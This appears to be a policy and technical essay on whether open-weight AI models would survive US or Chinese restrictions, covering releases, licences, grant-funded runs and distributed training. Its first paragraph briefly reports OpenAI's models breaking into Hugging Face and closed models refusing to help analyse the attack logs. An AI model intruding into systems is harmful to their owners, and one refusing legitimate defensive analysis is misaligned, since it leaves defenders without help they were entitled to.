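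Relying on an older model is a bigger problem in security work. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, released the month before, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Closed models had refused to help because the evidence contained real attack commands. The analysis took hours, when it would usually take days. A defender limited to a model 15 months behind might face attackers with a much newer one.

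Only a law against possessing or running the weights would restrict this source directly, and the authorities would struggle to enforce it on private machines. Enforcement would be easier for the largest models, because most people have to run them on rented machines. At one byte per parameter, a model of Ergo's size needs about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on a cheap disk but is far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

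### Companies outside the restricting country

The United States can make Chinese models harder for Americans to use, and it can restrict American developers. If Americans had lost access to new Chinese models, they would have fallen back on Ergo, and by Raschka's figures the lag on 3 December would have been about three months longer. If American companies had stopped publishing instead, the lag would have been the same, because the leading open model was Chinese.

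The American position had also improved only that week, when Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. Lambert (2026) says in *Podcast #21* of his newsletter, Interconnects, that the leading American open model before then was Inkling 2 Small, from the start-up Thinking Machines, and that it was about level with Zhipu's older GLM 5.3.

Americans who lost both Chinese and American open releases could still use models from Mistral in France. Amazon (2026) published scores for open models from all three countries when it introduced Ergo. The table gives scores on four of the tests and includes Anthropic's closed models Opus 5.5 (current generation) and Opus 4.8 (previous generation) for comparison.

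| Model | Country | DeepSWE | AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | US | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM 5.3 | China | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 67.3 | 45.6 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 59.1 | 57.8 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | 56.6 | 49.7 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
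| Beam | US | 42.0 | 48.5 | 1.0 | 26.4 |
| Opus 5.5 (closed) | US | 71.3 | 69.5 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | US | 60.1 | 45.6 | 9.0 | 40.8 |

Ergo beats every other open model on Amazon's own tasks, but that result deserves the least weight because Amazon ran most of these tests itself and wants customers for Ergo. Amazon did report that Kimi was ahead on the other three tests. Mistral Large 4 scores close to Opus 4.8 on two of the four tests, well above it on one and below it on the science test. Someone left with only Mistral's model would therefore lose real capability but still have something like the previous generation of closed models.

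The table also shows that the gap between open models and Opus 5.5 varies widely by benchmark, which a single lag figure does not show. Kimi and Ergo both beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, but on Terminal-Bench Science the best open model scores little more than half as much as Opus 5.5.

American law cannot order a French company to keep its weights private, so Mistral would stop releasing open models only if it chose to, ran out of money or faced a similar law at home. American chip controls could slow Mistral, as the rule on remote chips may slow Moonshot, but that rule was not aimed at France.

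### American companies that publish weights

According to Lambert's list, four American developers released notable open models in the last quarter of 2026. Reflection AI published Beam on 5 October and Thinking Machines published Inkling 2 Small on 5 November. Amazon's Ergo and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 Super followed on 1 December. Meta has Muse Spark Open, and OpenAI and Google have published smaller models. Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, said that with so much pressure on China, everyone in the United States now seemed to be releasing a model.

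Ergo shows how hard these releases are to predict. Amazon had closed its AGI laboratory in July, and Brand said that nobody expected a model from the company after that. But Amazon has commercial reasons to publish an open model. It rents out computers and designs its own chips, and a popular open model gives customers something to run on them. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted a good open model and were worried about depending on China. Amazon tuned Ergo for its own chips, and TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easy the model would be to run elsewhere at first.

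Nvidia's motive is similar but broader. It sells chips to almost everyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when more companies do either. It publishes the training code for its Nemotron models and whatever data it legally can, which helps other companies train their own. Interconnects cites reports that Nvidia is spending $26 billion on the effort, and predicts that open-source AI will depend increasingly on Nvidia's money over the next few years.

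That dependence is a weakness. Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* gives three ways Nvidia might pull back. Nemotron could become good enough to compete with Nvidia's largest customers. The leading laboratories could build their own chips, and Nvidia would lose the profits that pay for its models. Or Nvidia could do so well at training that it decided to keep its chips and its best models for itself.

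Some of these companies are also changing the terms on which they release models. Ergo comes with an acceptable-use policy and a revenue-sharing licence, which requires some commercial users to pay the developer a share of what they earn from the model. Brand called such licences increasingly common. Not every American developer uses them. NVIDIA, for example, released a recent small Nemotron model under OpenMDW, a standard open-model licence. A model probably still qualifies for the export exclusion for published material if its developer charges for commercial use, but it might not if the developer charges people for passing on copies.

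The United States can easily enforce its laws against all these developers. A licensing rule or a general law against release could stop them immediately. They are therefore the least secure source of open models if the United States imposes the restriction, and the most secure if China does.

### Marin's run on donated chips

Marin is an open research project that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024 and that now belongs to Open Athena, a non-profit organisation. It publishes its weights, data recipes, code and training logs, and anyone can watch its runs live. Its largest model so far has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token, and the team trained it on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took:

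C ≈ 6 × (2.3 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a fortieth of the 10^26 FLOP at which the state frontier-model laws start to apply. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori paid for the chips, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) explains how the gift of 768 Nvidia GB200 chips shaped the project. The team received the chips on 15 July and had until December to produce the best model it could. It planned about 25 days of preparation, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve. Each week the engineers asked whether another week of tuning would improve the model more than starting training straight away. They kept close to designs they had already tested because a failed run would have left no time for a second attempt.

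Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text and code, finished on 5 November, 26 days early. Before the run, the team published a forecast of the model's performance, extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller. Two earlier models had performed within 1% of their forecasts. Two weeks into the run, Hall (2026) reported in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it was following its predictions so closely that it was "almost boringly" smooth, and that training resumed automatically after hardware failures.

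Pretraining produces a base model, which then needs further training, called post-training, to learn to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Marin is further behind in post-training than in pretraining. Its previous model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. After post-training, it was 9 to 15 months behind the best open models of similar size, according to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026). Feuer writes that there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Commercial start-ups buy such data privately, while Marin has chosen to work in the open.

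Marin has its own computers, but it also relies on other open developers for pretraining data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a collection of 152 open datasets and reports that most of the data comes from a handful of open-source laboratories. If those laboratories stopped publishing, Marin would keep the data it has but would find it harder to get more.

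### Europe's public supercomputers

A European project is trying something larger on publicly funded machines. EUROPA, a consortium of the Italian company Domyn and two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, won a place in a European Union competition to build an open model. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes the consortium's tests on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich that hundreds of research projects share. The test model had 952 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active.

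JUPITER's designers built it for science in general, and its network is slow compared with the connections inside each node. Data moves between a GPU and its neighbouring CPU 36 times as fast as between nodes. In the first tests, each GPU processed about 90 tokens per second. The engineers raised this to about 1,300, partly by cutting the communication needed to update the parameters and partly by moving temporary data into CPU memory.

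These tests measured speed. At 1,300 tokens per second each, a group of 384 chips would process about 500,000 tokens per second and take about 417 days to get through the 18 trillion tokens that Marin used. Four such groups could finish in about 104 days if working together didn't slow them down, but the consortium would have to secure more than 1,500 chips on a shared machine for over three months. Whether it could do so depends more on public priorities than on engineering.

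### How well Long's objection to grants holds up

Long's claim that each grant pays for a single model with no successor has held up worst among Long's objections to grants. Marin trained its first model, with 8 billion parameters, on chips that Google donated. The model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. Marin has since trained four larger models, the latest with about 20 times as much compute as Snowball, and its full-time staff has grown from one person to ten.

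Long still has a point about continuity. Marin's progress depended on finding a second backer, and the Huang Foundation's grant covers computing only "over the coming year". Hall also recalls that the team began training its 32-billion-parameter model on chips Google could take back at short notice, and that the project's one full-time employee struggled to keep the run going until it moved to a stable machine.

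Patrons do influence what gets built, as Long warned. The European competition required a model with at least 400 billion parameters that covered all 24 official EU languages and complied with the EU's AI Act. In Marin's case, the gift determined the scale and the deadline, and the team had to move its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's. However, according to the published accounts, the staff chose the architecture and data. A company's open release also needs approval from managers, who can withdraw it as easily as a foundation can.

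Long's strongest objection is that grants may not cover larger runs. Lambert thinks the cost of training useful models is rising to billions of dollars and has already begun to push non-profits out of frontier-scale work. Marin's run was far smaller. At the H100 speed and price assumed earlier, its 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $3.5 million in chip time, before salaries and failed experiments. That is close to the €3 million that BLOOM's final run cost. Grants have continued to pay for runs at this price, but nobody has shown that they will pay for one a hundred times as expensive.

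Better training methods could make budgets matter less. The start-up Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, worth about $500,000, according to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). A run costing about $4 million beat every publicly available open base model. Magic measured how well the models predicted unseen text, which is a good test of pretraining but does not show how they would perform as agents. If a project like Marin could reproduce this efficiency, its grant would buy a much stronger model. However, companies with larger budgets could use the same methods and would probably stay ahead.

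### Other ways the supply could end

The Chinese government could cut off the leading source of open models even if the US took no action. In July 2026, Uren wrote of emerging reports that it was considering export limits on new open-weight models. Until then it had presented AI as a global public good, and Chinese companies had used open releases to win acceptance abroad. Zhipu's product director, Zixuan Li, said in 2025 that openness was necessary "right now" for people to use its models. Uren suspects that the government will grow less comfortable with open releases as the models get better at hacking, because anyone can remove their safeguards.

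No such limit had stopped the main releases by early November. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights three days after Uren's article. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the release of Zhipu's GLM 5.3 to August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. The reports may have been wrong, or the decision may have been slow. If the limits come, they will be more effective than anything Washington has proposed, because Beijing can give Moonshot and Zhipu direct orders before they upload a model.

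Economic pressure could have the same result more gradually. In *Open Weight Durability*, the AI researcher James Betker writes that he can "all but guarantee" that open releases do not pay for themselves at any company now making them. He attributes them to overinvestment in AI, prestige, light regulation and OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else. Companies that are behind have little to lose by giving a model away. Betker doubts that a Chinese laboratory would openly release a model that beat Claude and GPT, and notes that Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead.

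This account fits Meta's record well, and it suggests that developers may keep releasing open models only as long as those models are not quite the best. If so, open models would not overtake the best closed models, but a lag of a few months would not be a sign that the supply is failing.

Companies used to defend open releases by pointing to the free software that outside developers built around them. Betker thinks this argument has weakened, because most models now work with the same software and users can easily switch between them. He sees more promise in companies that sell something alongside the model, such as Nvidia with its chips or Thinking Machines with its service for customizing models. Amazon's release of Ergo fits that pattern, but it will take a few months of sales to tell whether it is profitable.

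Lambert is more pessimistic about the companies that depend on the models themselves. He expects Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu to show signs of financial trouble in the coming years if they keep giving away their strongest models. Revenue-sharing licences are one attempt to avoid this, and he calls it a crucial question whether they bring in enough money. Developers are also releasing fewer base models without reasoning training, which gives outsiders less freedom to adapt the models. He thinks open models will most likely serve many specialised uses while closed models keep the most valuable markets. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-term outcome as depending more on economics than on ability.

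Lambert proposes a consortium of companies that would share the cost of a set of open models. Each company might pay a tenth or even a fiftieth of the cost of a frontier model, and in return could influence the model's size or get early access. His first instinct is that such a consortium would fail, because training a model takes focus and a committee has to please everyone. But he thinks it will happen anyway once enough businesses rely on open models and too few companies are willing to provide them. The consortium could train its models centrally, so it would compete with distributed training as a source of open models.

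### What survives each restriction

The number of these sources still available to an American user would depend on which restriction the US government chose. This section considers three possibilities, none of which is in force. The first forbids Americans to import new Chinese models, as Hawley's bill would. The second requires American developers to get a licence before publishing weights, and officials refuse to grant one. The third forbids anyone in the United States to publish or host large models, wherever they come from. The second and third are assumed to apply to models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, which would include Marin's run.

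| Source | Ban on Chinese models | Licence rule for American weights | General release law | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies already downloaded | Survive | Survive | Survive on private machines; American hosts remove theirs | Survive on private machines |
| New models from Chinese companies | Lost to Americans, available elsewhere | Survive | Survive on foreign hosts | Lost to Americans, available elsewhere |
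| New models from other countries, such as Mistral's | Survive | Survive | Survive on foreign hosts | Survive on foreign hosts |
| New models from American companies | Survive | Only those below the threshold | Only those below the threshold | Only those below the threshold |
| Donated computers in the US (Marin) | Survive | Only models below the threshold | Only models below the threshold | Only models below the threshold |
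| Public computers in Europe (EUROPA) | Survive | Survive | Survive on foreign hosts | Survive on foreign hosts |

If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP instead, Marin could, under all three laws, publish a model trained with 40 times the compute of its latest run. If Congress also made it illegal to download or use large foreign models, law-abiding Americans could no longer get them from foreign hosts, but everyone else still could. If Beijing closed its own companies' models while the three American laws were in force, the rest of the world would be left with old copies, small American models and whatever Europe and other countries produced. Judging by Mistral Large 4, new open models would then be roughly a generation behind the closed ones.

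## Sizing a distributed training run from scratch

Marin and EUROPA train on chips that sit close together and exchange data over fast cables. The machines in a distributed run have to communicate over the internet, so they must exchange far less data. This wastes some of their computation, and the organisers must find enough machines to make up for the waste.

### Full updates on a 60-megabit link

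The simplest way to divide a run is data parallelism. Each machine or cluster, called a node, holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. After every batch, the nodes average their calculated changes to each parameter and apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. Inside a data centre, a whole training step can take less than a second. Epoch AI calculated how long DeepSeek V3 would take to train over home connections, which typically upload at about 60 megabits per second.

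DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of about 63 million. That makes roughly 235,000 updates. Each update contains one 32-bit number per parameter and crosses the link twice, once on the way up and once on the way down:

2 × (6.71 × 10^11) × 32 bits ÷ (6 × 10^7 bits per second) ≈ 7.2 × 10^5 seconds, or about 8 days

At 8 days each, 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years. If the nodes had to finish each exchange within ten minutes, they could train a model with at most about 600 million parameters.

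A mixture-of-experts design makes the problem worse. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but the nodes still have to exchange changes to all of them.

### Exchanging less, and less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges. It works in rounds:

1. All nodes start with the same weights.
2. Each node trains alone on its own data for many "inner steps", perhaps 500.
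3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones to find its total change.
4. The nodes average their changes, apply the result in one "outer step", and start the next round from the same weights again.

With 500 inner steps, the nodes exchange data once every 500 steps instead of after every one, and the original experiments found only a small loss of quality. Even so, training DeepSeek V3 over home connections would need 470 exchanges of about 8 days each, which would take more than ten years.

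The nodes can also send less data in each exchange. One way is to use fewer bits for each number (quantisation). INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, used 8 bits, and later experiments used 4. Another way is to send only the largest changes (sparsification). A node can save the changes it leaves out and add them to the next round's, so that small changes in the same direction add up until they are large enough to send.

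SparseLoCo combines these methods with DiLoCo. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in the largest completed run so far. SparseLoCo divides most of the model's changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

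If DeepSeek V3's nodes could combine 500 inner steps with this compression, and each downloaded a single averaged update, their exchanges would take about 27 days in total. But Covenant-72B's training run used only 30 inner steps, and Epoch AI cautions that developers have not tested many of these methods together or at scale. The nodes can avoid some of the remaining delay by sending one part of the model while they train the rest. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is unlikely to limit the size of distributed runs soon.

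### Splitting the layers among machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo still require every node to hold a full copy of the model in memory. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.15 terabytes for a 72-billion-parameter model. That just fits on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the minimum for joining Covenant-72B. A trillion-parameter model would need about eleven of these eight-chip machines for each copy.

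Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. The first machine processes a piece of text and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. After the last layer, corrections pass back through the machines in reverse order. A participant with one consumer graphics card can help train a model many times too large for that card's memory.

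The activations are large too. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers. For one text of about 4,000 tokens, the activations passed between two layers total 67 megabytes and take about five seconds to send over a 100-megabit-per-second link. If every layer ran on a different machine, a single forward pass would take about three minutes, and training requires hundreds of thousands of passes.

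Pluralis compresses the activations by designing the model so that every layer's output is restricted to a small set of directions. These directions are stored on every machine in advance, so a machine can send just the position along each direction and the next one can reconstruct the full activations exactly. This makes the data about 100 times smaller and cuts the five seconds to 0.05. However, it also makes the model more constrained. Pluralis's 8.6-billion-parameter model would have had about 12 billion parameters without the restriction.

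Larger models suit this method better. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, calculate that doubling a model's width doubles the data crossing each boundary but quadruples the computation on each side, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting. In data parallelism, by contrast, the size of an update grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

Splitting the layers also makes the machines depend on one another. The pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so the organisers need several machines for each stage in case some leave. Machines holding the same layers must still average their weights. In Pluralis's 2026 run, they averaged 5% of the weights every 20 steps, in the background, so averaging all the weights took 400 steps.

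### The cost in extra compute

When nodes train alone for longer, their copies drift apart, and averaging them gives a slightly worse model than training one copy would. Epoch AI calculates from a 2025 study that going from one node to eight with DiLoCo has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost the same again, a run with n nodes would need this many times the compute of a central run of equal quality:

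penalty ≈ n^0.195

| Copies of the model | Penalty | Central run of equal quality to 10^24 FLOP distributed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 20 | 1.8 | 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP |

Epoch AI calls its figure of 6 for 10,000 nodes a naive extrapolation, and the real penalty could be higher or lower. The penalty depends on how many separate copies of the model are training. If each copy's layers are split across 100 machines, 10,000 machines hold only 100 copies, and the formula gives 2.5. Better ways of averaging may also help. *SPICE* (November 2026) reports that nodes do better when they exchange fewer numbers with more partners, and that this limits the loss of quality as the number of copies grows.

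Distributed training over a small network may produce a model nearly as capable as centralized training would with the same compute. Epoch AI estimates from INTELLECT-1's benchmark results that the model, which was trained this way, was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute.

Distributed machines also spend time waiting, so each chip does less work. Pluralis's 2026 run processed 63% as many tokens per unit of theoretical chip speed as a central cluster of H100s. This loss comes on top of the penalty in the table. It makes the run longer or requires more machines, but it does not make the model worse.

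### The runs so far

The compute figures below come from the formula 6 × N × D, except the one for Pluralis-8B, which Pluralis measured.

| Run | Period | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved nodes | Up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved nodes, number not stated | Not stated |
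| Pluralis's 7.5B open run | 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | 303, open to anyone | Over 1,700 consumer GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | September 2025 to early 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 nodes at a time on average, at least 70 in all, open to anyone | At least 8 B200s per node |
| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | About 60 outside nodes at a time, 330 in all | Mostly consumer GPUs, plus Pluralis's own nodes |
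| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | One organiser | 48 A100s in five data centres |

As of December 2026, no larger distributed training run appears to have been completed since Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B used less than 1/200 of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the state laws, and about a fifth of the compute that Marin used.

A large run does not always produce a good model. Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored 24.2% on MMLU, compared with INTELLECT-1's 32.7%. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes Consilience as a test of whether the company's network could train at that scale, and says the company would now turn from proving the method to improving performance.

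The Pluralis runs come closest to the popular picture of volunteers with gaming computers. In the 2026 run, outside nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, while the system kept processing about 170,000 tokens per second. When many nodes left at once, around step 40,000, the model's error rose, then fell back within a few thousand steps.

Pluralis supplied some of the run's computing power alongside the volunteers. It ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the pool's theoretical computing speed, on its own machines, and it also provided four nodes in each of the five middle stages. Outside nodes needed 80 gigabytes of memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. Their median memory was 504 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has, so many of them were probably rented or institutional servers.

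Avraham and colleagues report that the model's error closely followed that of a central run. But the central run used the same compression and averaging, so the comparison shows only that unreliable machines did little harm, not how much the compression reduced the model's quality. The central run also covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

### How Covenant-72B worked

Covenant AI organised its run on Bittensor, a blockchain whose participants earn tokens for contributing computing power. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. In each round, a node trained for 20 minutes, compressed its changes to the model and uploaded them to cloud storage. The other nodes then downloaded the selected uploads and updated their copies.

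An open run needs protection against participants who submit junk or copy others' work to collect the reward. A validator, a participant who checks submissions, applied a sample of the submitted changes to the model and measured whether its predictions improved. It also compared the improvement on the data assigned to the submitting node with the improvement on other data. If the node had trained on its assigned data, its change should improve the model more on that data, and a node whose change improved it less there received a negative score. The system also scaled down unusually large changes so that no single node could dominate the average.

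The organisers allowed up to 20 nodes to contribute to each round, and an average of 16.9 did. At one point participation was too low for the planned schedule, so the team had to hold the learning rate (which sets how far each step changes the weights) constant for 13,500 steps to let training continue long enough to reach its target.

Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the nodes spent 94.5% of their time computing. For INTELLECT-1, the figure was about 82%, with a pause of 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of computing.

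The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds the paper gives, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. One node's changes are about 16 gigabits after compression. At the stated speeds, uploading them would take 143 seconds, and downloading the changes from 19 other nodes would take about ten minutes. The nodes would have spent only about 62% of their time computing. The reported time fits much better if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as fast.

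The nodes very probably had fast connections, since few people keep eight B200s at home. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of renting such a machine at about $50 an hour. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) nonetheless describes the participants as working over home internet links. Covenant-72B is good evidence that separate owners of data-centre hardware can train a model together, but weaker evidence about what households could do.

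### How good Covenant-72B is

Lidin and colleagues compared the base model with two centrally trained ones of similar size, K2 from the research group LLM360 and Meta's Llama 2 70B:

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
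| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 on two, and trailed by modest margins on most of the others. This is a respectable result for a model that used less compute than either, and it suggests that distributing the training did not ruin it.

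The comparison does not rule out that distributed training made the model worse. Covenant-72B trained on newer web data with better filtering, and its final phase included instructions, mathematics and code. These differences may well have raised its exam scores, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not control for them. To measure the effect of distribution, someone would have to train the same model on the same data in one data centre.

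The two competing models, Llama 2 (2023) and K2 (2024), were also old. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, described Covenant-72B as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

### Claims to larger runs

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but was trained on a thousandth as many tokens. Its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped the run after about two days to save money and calls it a test of the system. At the run's speed of 9,000 tokens per second, training on Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken almost four years.

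The test still supports splitting layers at this scale, since Orion's chips worked about 65% as fast as they would have side by side. Cruz also points out that one copy of the model ran on sixteen A100s rented for as little as $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant node. But the A100s cost more for the same amount of computing, because the node's eight B200s have about 3.6 times their theoretical speed.

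The blockchain company 0G points to DiLoCoX, a training method that researchers demonstrated on a 107-billion-parameter model in 2025. The demonstration did not produce a downloadable model comparable to Covenant-72B.

In April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, left the Bittensor network, sold about $10 million of its tokens and accused a Bittensor co-founder of controlling it centrally. Other participants restarted the training system from its open-source code, according to BlockEden.xyz, and announced a larger run for May, to train a model with a trillion parameters. No results from that run appear to have been released by December.

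The group did publish an 8.6-billion-parameter model in August. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, the model's accompanying page, describes a contest in which participants independently trained the current best version further and submitted the result. A submission replaced the champion only if it predicted text better by a set margin. Over 70 days, 203 of 2,163 challengers won.

A contest like this needs little bandwidth. A participant downloads about 17 gigabytes to start, which takes under 40 minutes at 60 megabits per second, and uploads one finished version. But each participant must be able to train the whole model alone, and the work of more than nine in ten challengers went unused. The winning model averages 62.3% on eleven benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, though it is an eighth of the size. Dendrite Holdings does not name the training datasets or check whether they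 contained test questions, so part of the lead may come from the data. It also doesn't describe the first version, so it is unclear whether the participants trained the model from scratch.

Core Automation's two-site run of November 2026 used a 25-gigabit link between its sites, more than 400 times as fast as the home connection in Epoch AI's example. A full DeepSeek V3 update would cross that link in 29 minutes. The run's success is therefore evidence about linking data centres, but only weak evidence about training over the public internet.

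### How many machines could take part

If the methods work, the next limit is the supply of chips. Pluralis-8B turned applicants away because it admitted only about 60 outside nodes at once, but just 612 distinct internet addresses tried to join during the whole run. All the machines, including Pluralis's own, had a combined theoretical speed of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second, equal to about 40 H100s. Marin got far more computing power than that from a single donor.

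Larger networks have existed for other purposes. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Epoch AI calculates that a training network with that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. With a sixfold penalty, though, it would match a central run of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, not much more than Marin's. Folding@home's task was also easier because its volunteers ran separate simulations and did not need to exchange data with one another.

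Epoch AI's more optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. That much money would buy an AI data centre that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's mining chips can't train models, so the comparison shows only how much investment a network can attract when it pays its participants well.

Unused AI chips are a third possible source. At the end of 2025, the world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of them. One per cent of that stock, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks, not counting any slowdown from distributing the run. But the owners would have to agree to take part, and they can usually rent their chips to someone else.

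The largest distributed runs grew about twentyfold a year between 2020 and 2025, while the largest centralized ones grew fivefold. The distributed runs were still about a thousand times smaller. Epoch AI calculated that catching up would take five and a half years if both trends continued, and concluded that it would not happen this decade.

Distributed training grew more slowly than the trend over the following year. Twentyfold growth from Consilience would have meant a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest run to finish, used about 65% more compute than Consilience, and it had started before Epoch AI published its projection. One year is weak evidence, because a single big run could restore the trend, but there was no sign of one.

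### Checking the speed of the Templar network

Epoch AI also estimated the speed of Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, but this does not fit the time that Covenant-72B took to train. If the estimate is right, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take Templar about three and a half years and might be within reach of a somewhat larger network.

A network that fast would have finished the model's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training in about six days. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* dates the launch to 12 September 2025, and TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* reported that training had ended by early February 2026. The run therefore took up to five months.

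The figures in Lidin and colleagues' paper give a better estimate. In each training step, a node processed 192 texts of 2,048 tokens. With 30 steps per round and 16.9 nodes on average, the network processed about 200 million tokens per round. A round lasted 1,270 seconds, including the exchange, which gives 157,000 tokens per second. In FLOP, that is:

6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.57 × 10^5) ≈ 6.8 × 10^16 FLOP per second

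This is about a thirteenth of Epoch AI's estimate. It implies 81 days of training, which leaves time in the five months for interruptions and rounds with fewer nodes. It is also plausible for the hardware, at about 22% of the chips' theoretical speed. Epoch AI's estimate is more than twice the theoretical speed of 160 B200s at the usual precision. That estimate may be a peak speed for a less precise number format, although Epoch AI describes it as effective throughput.

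At the lower rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 47 years. Only a much larger network could attempt it.

### The network a bigger run would need

These numbers make it possible to size a future run. Suppose a project wanted to match the quality of Marin's run, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, in 100 days, using nodes like Covenant's. Each of those nodes performed about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3.5 × 10^22 in 100 days. The number of nodes, n, has to satisfy:

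n × (3.5 × 10^22) = (2.5 × 10^24) × n^0.195

The project would need about 200 nodes, or 1,600 B200s. Without the efficiency penalty of distributed training, it would need about 72 nodes, so most of the machines would be making up for that loss. Matching a central run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 20,000 nodes with 160,000 chips. The 200-node network would be twelve times the size of Covenant's, which is ambitious but imaginable. The 20,000-node network would require about a thousand times as many participants as any of these projects has kept working at once on hardware of that kind.

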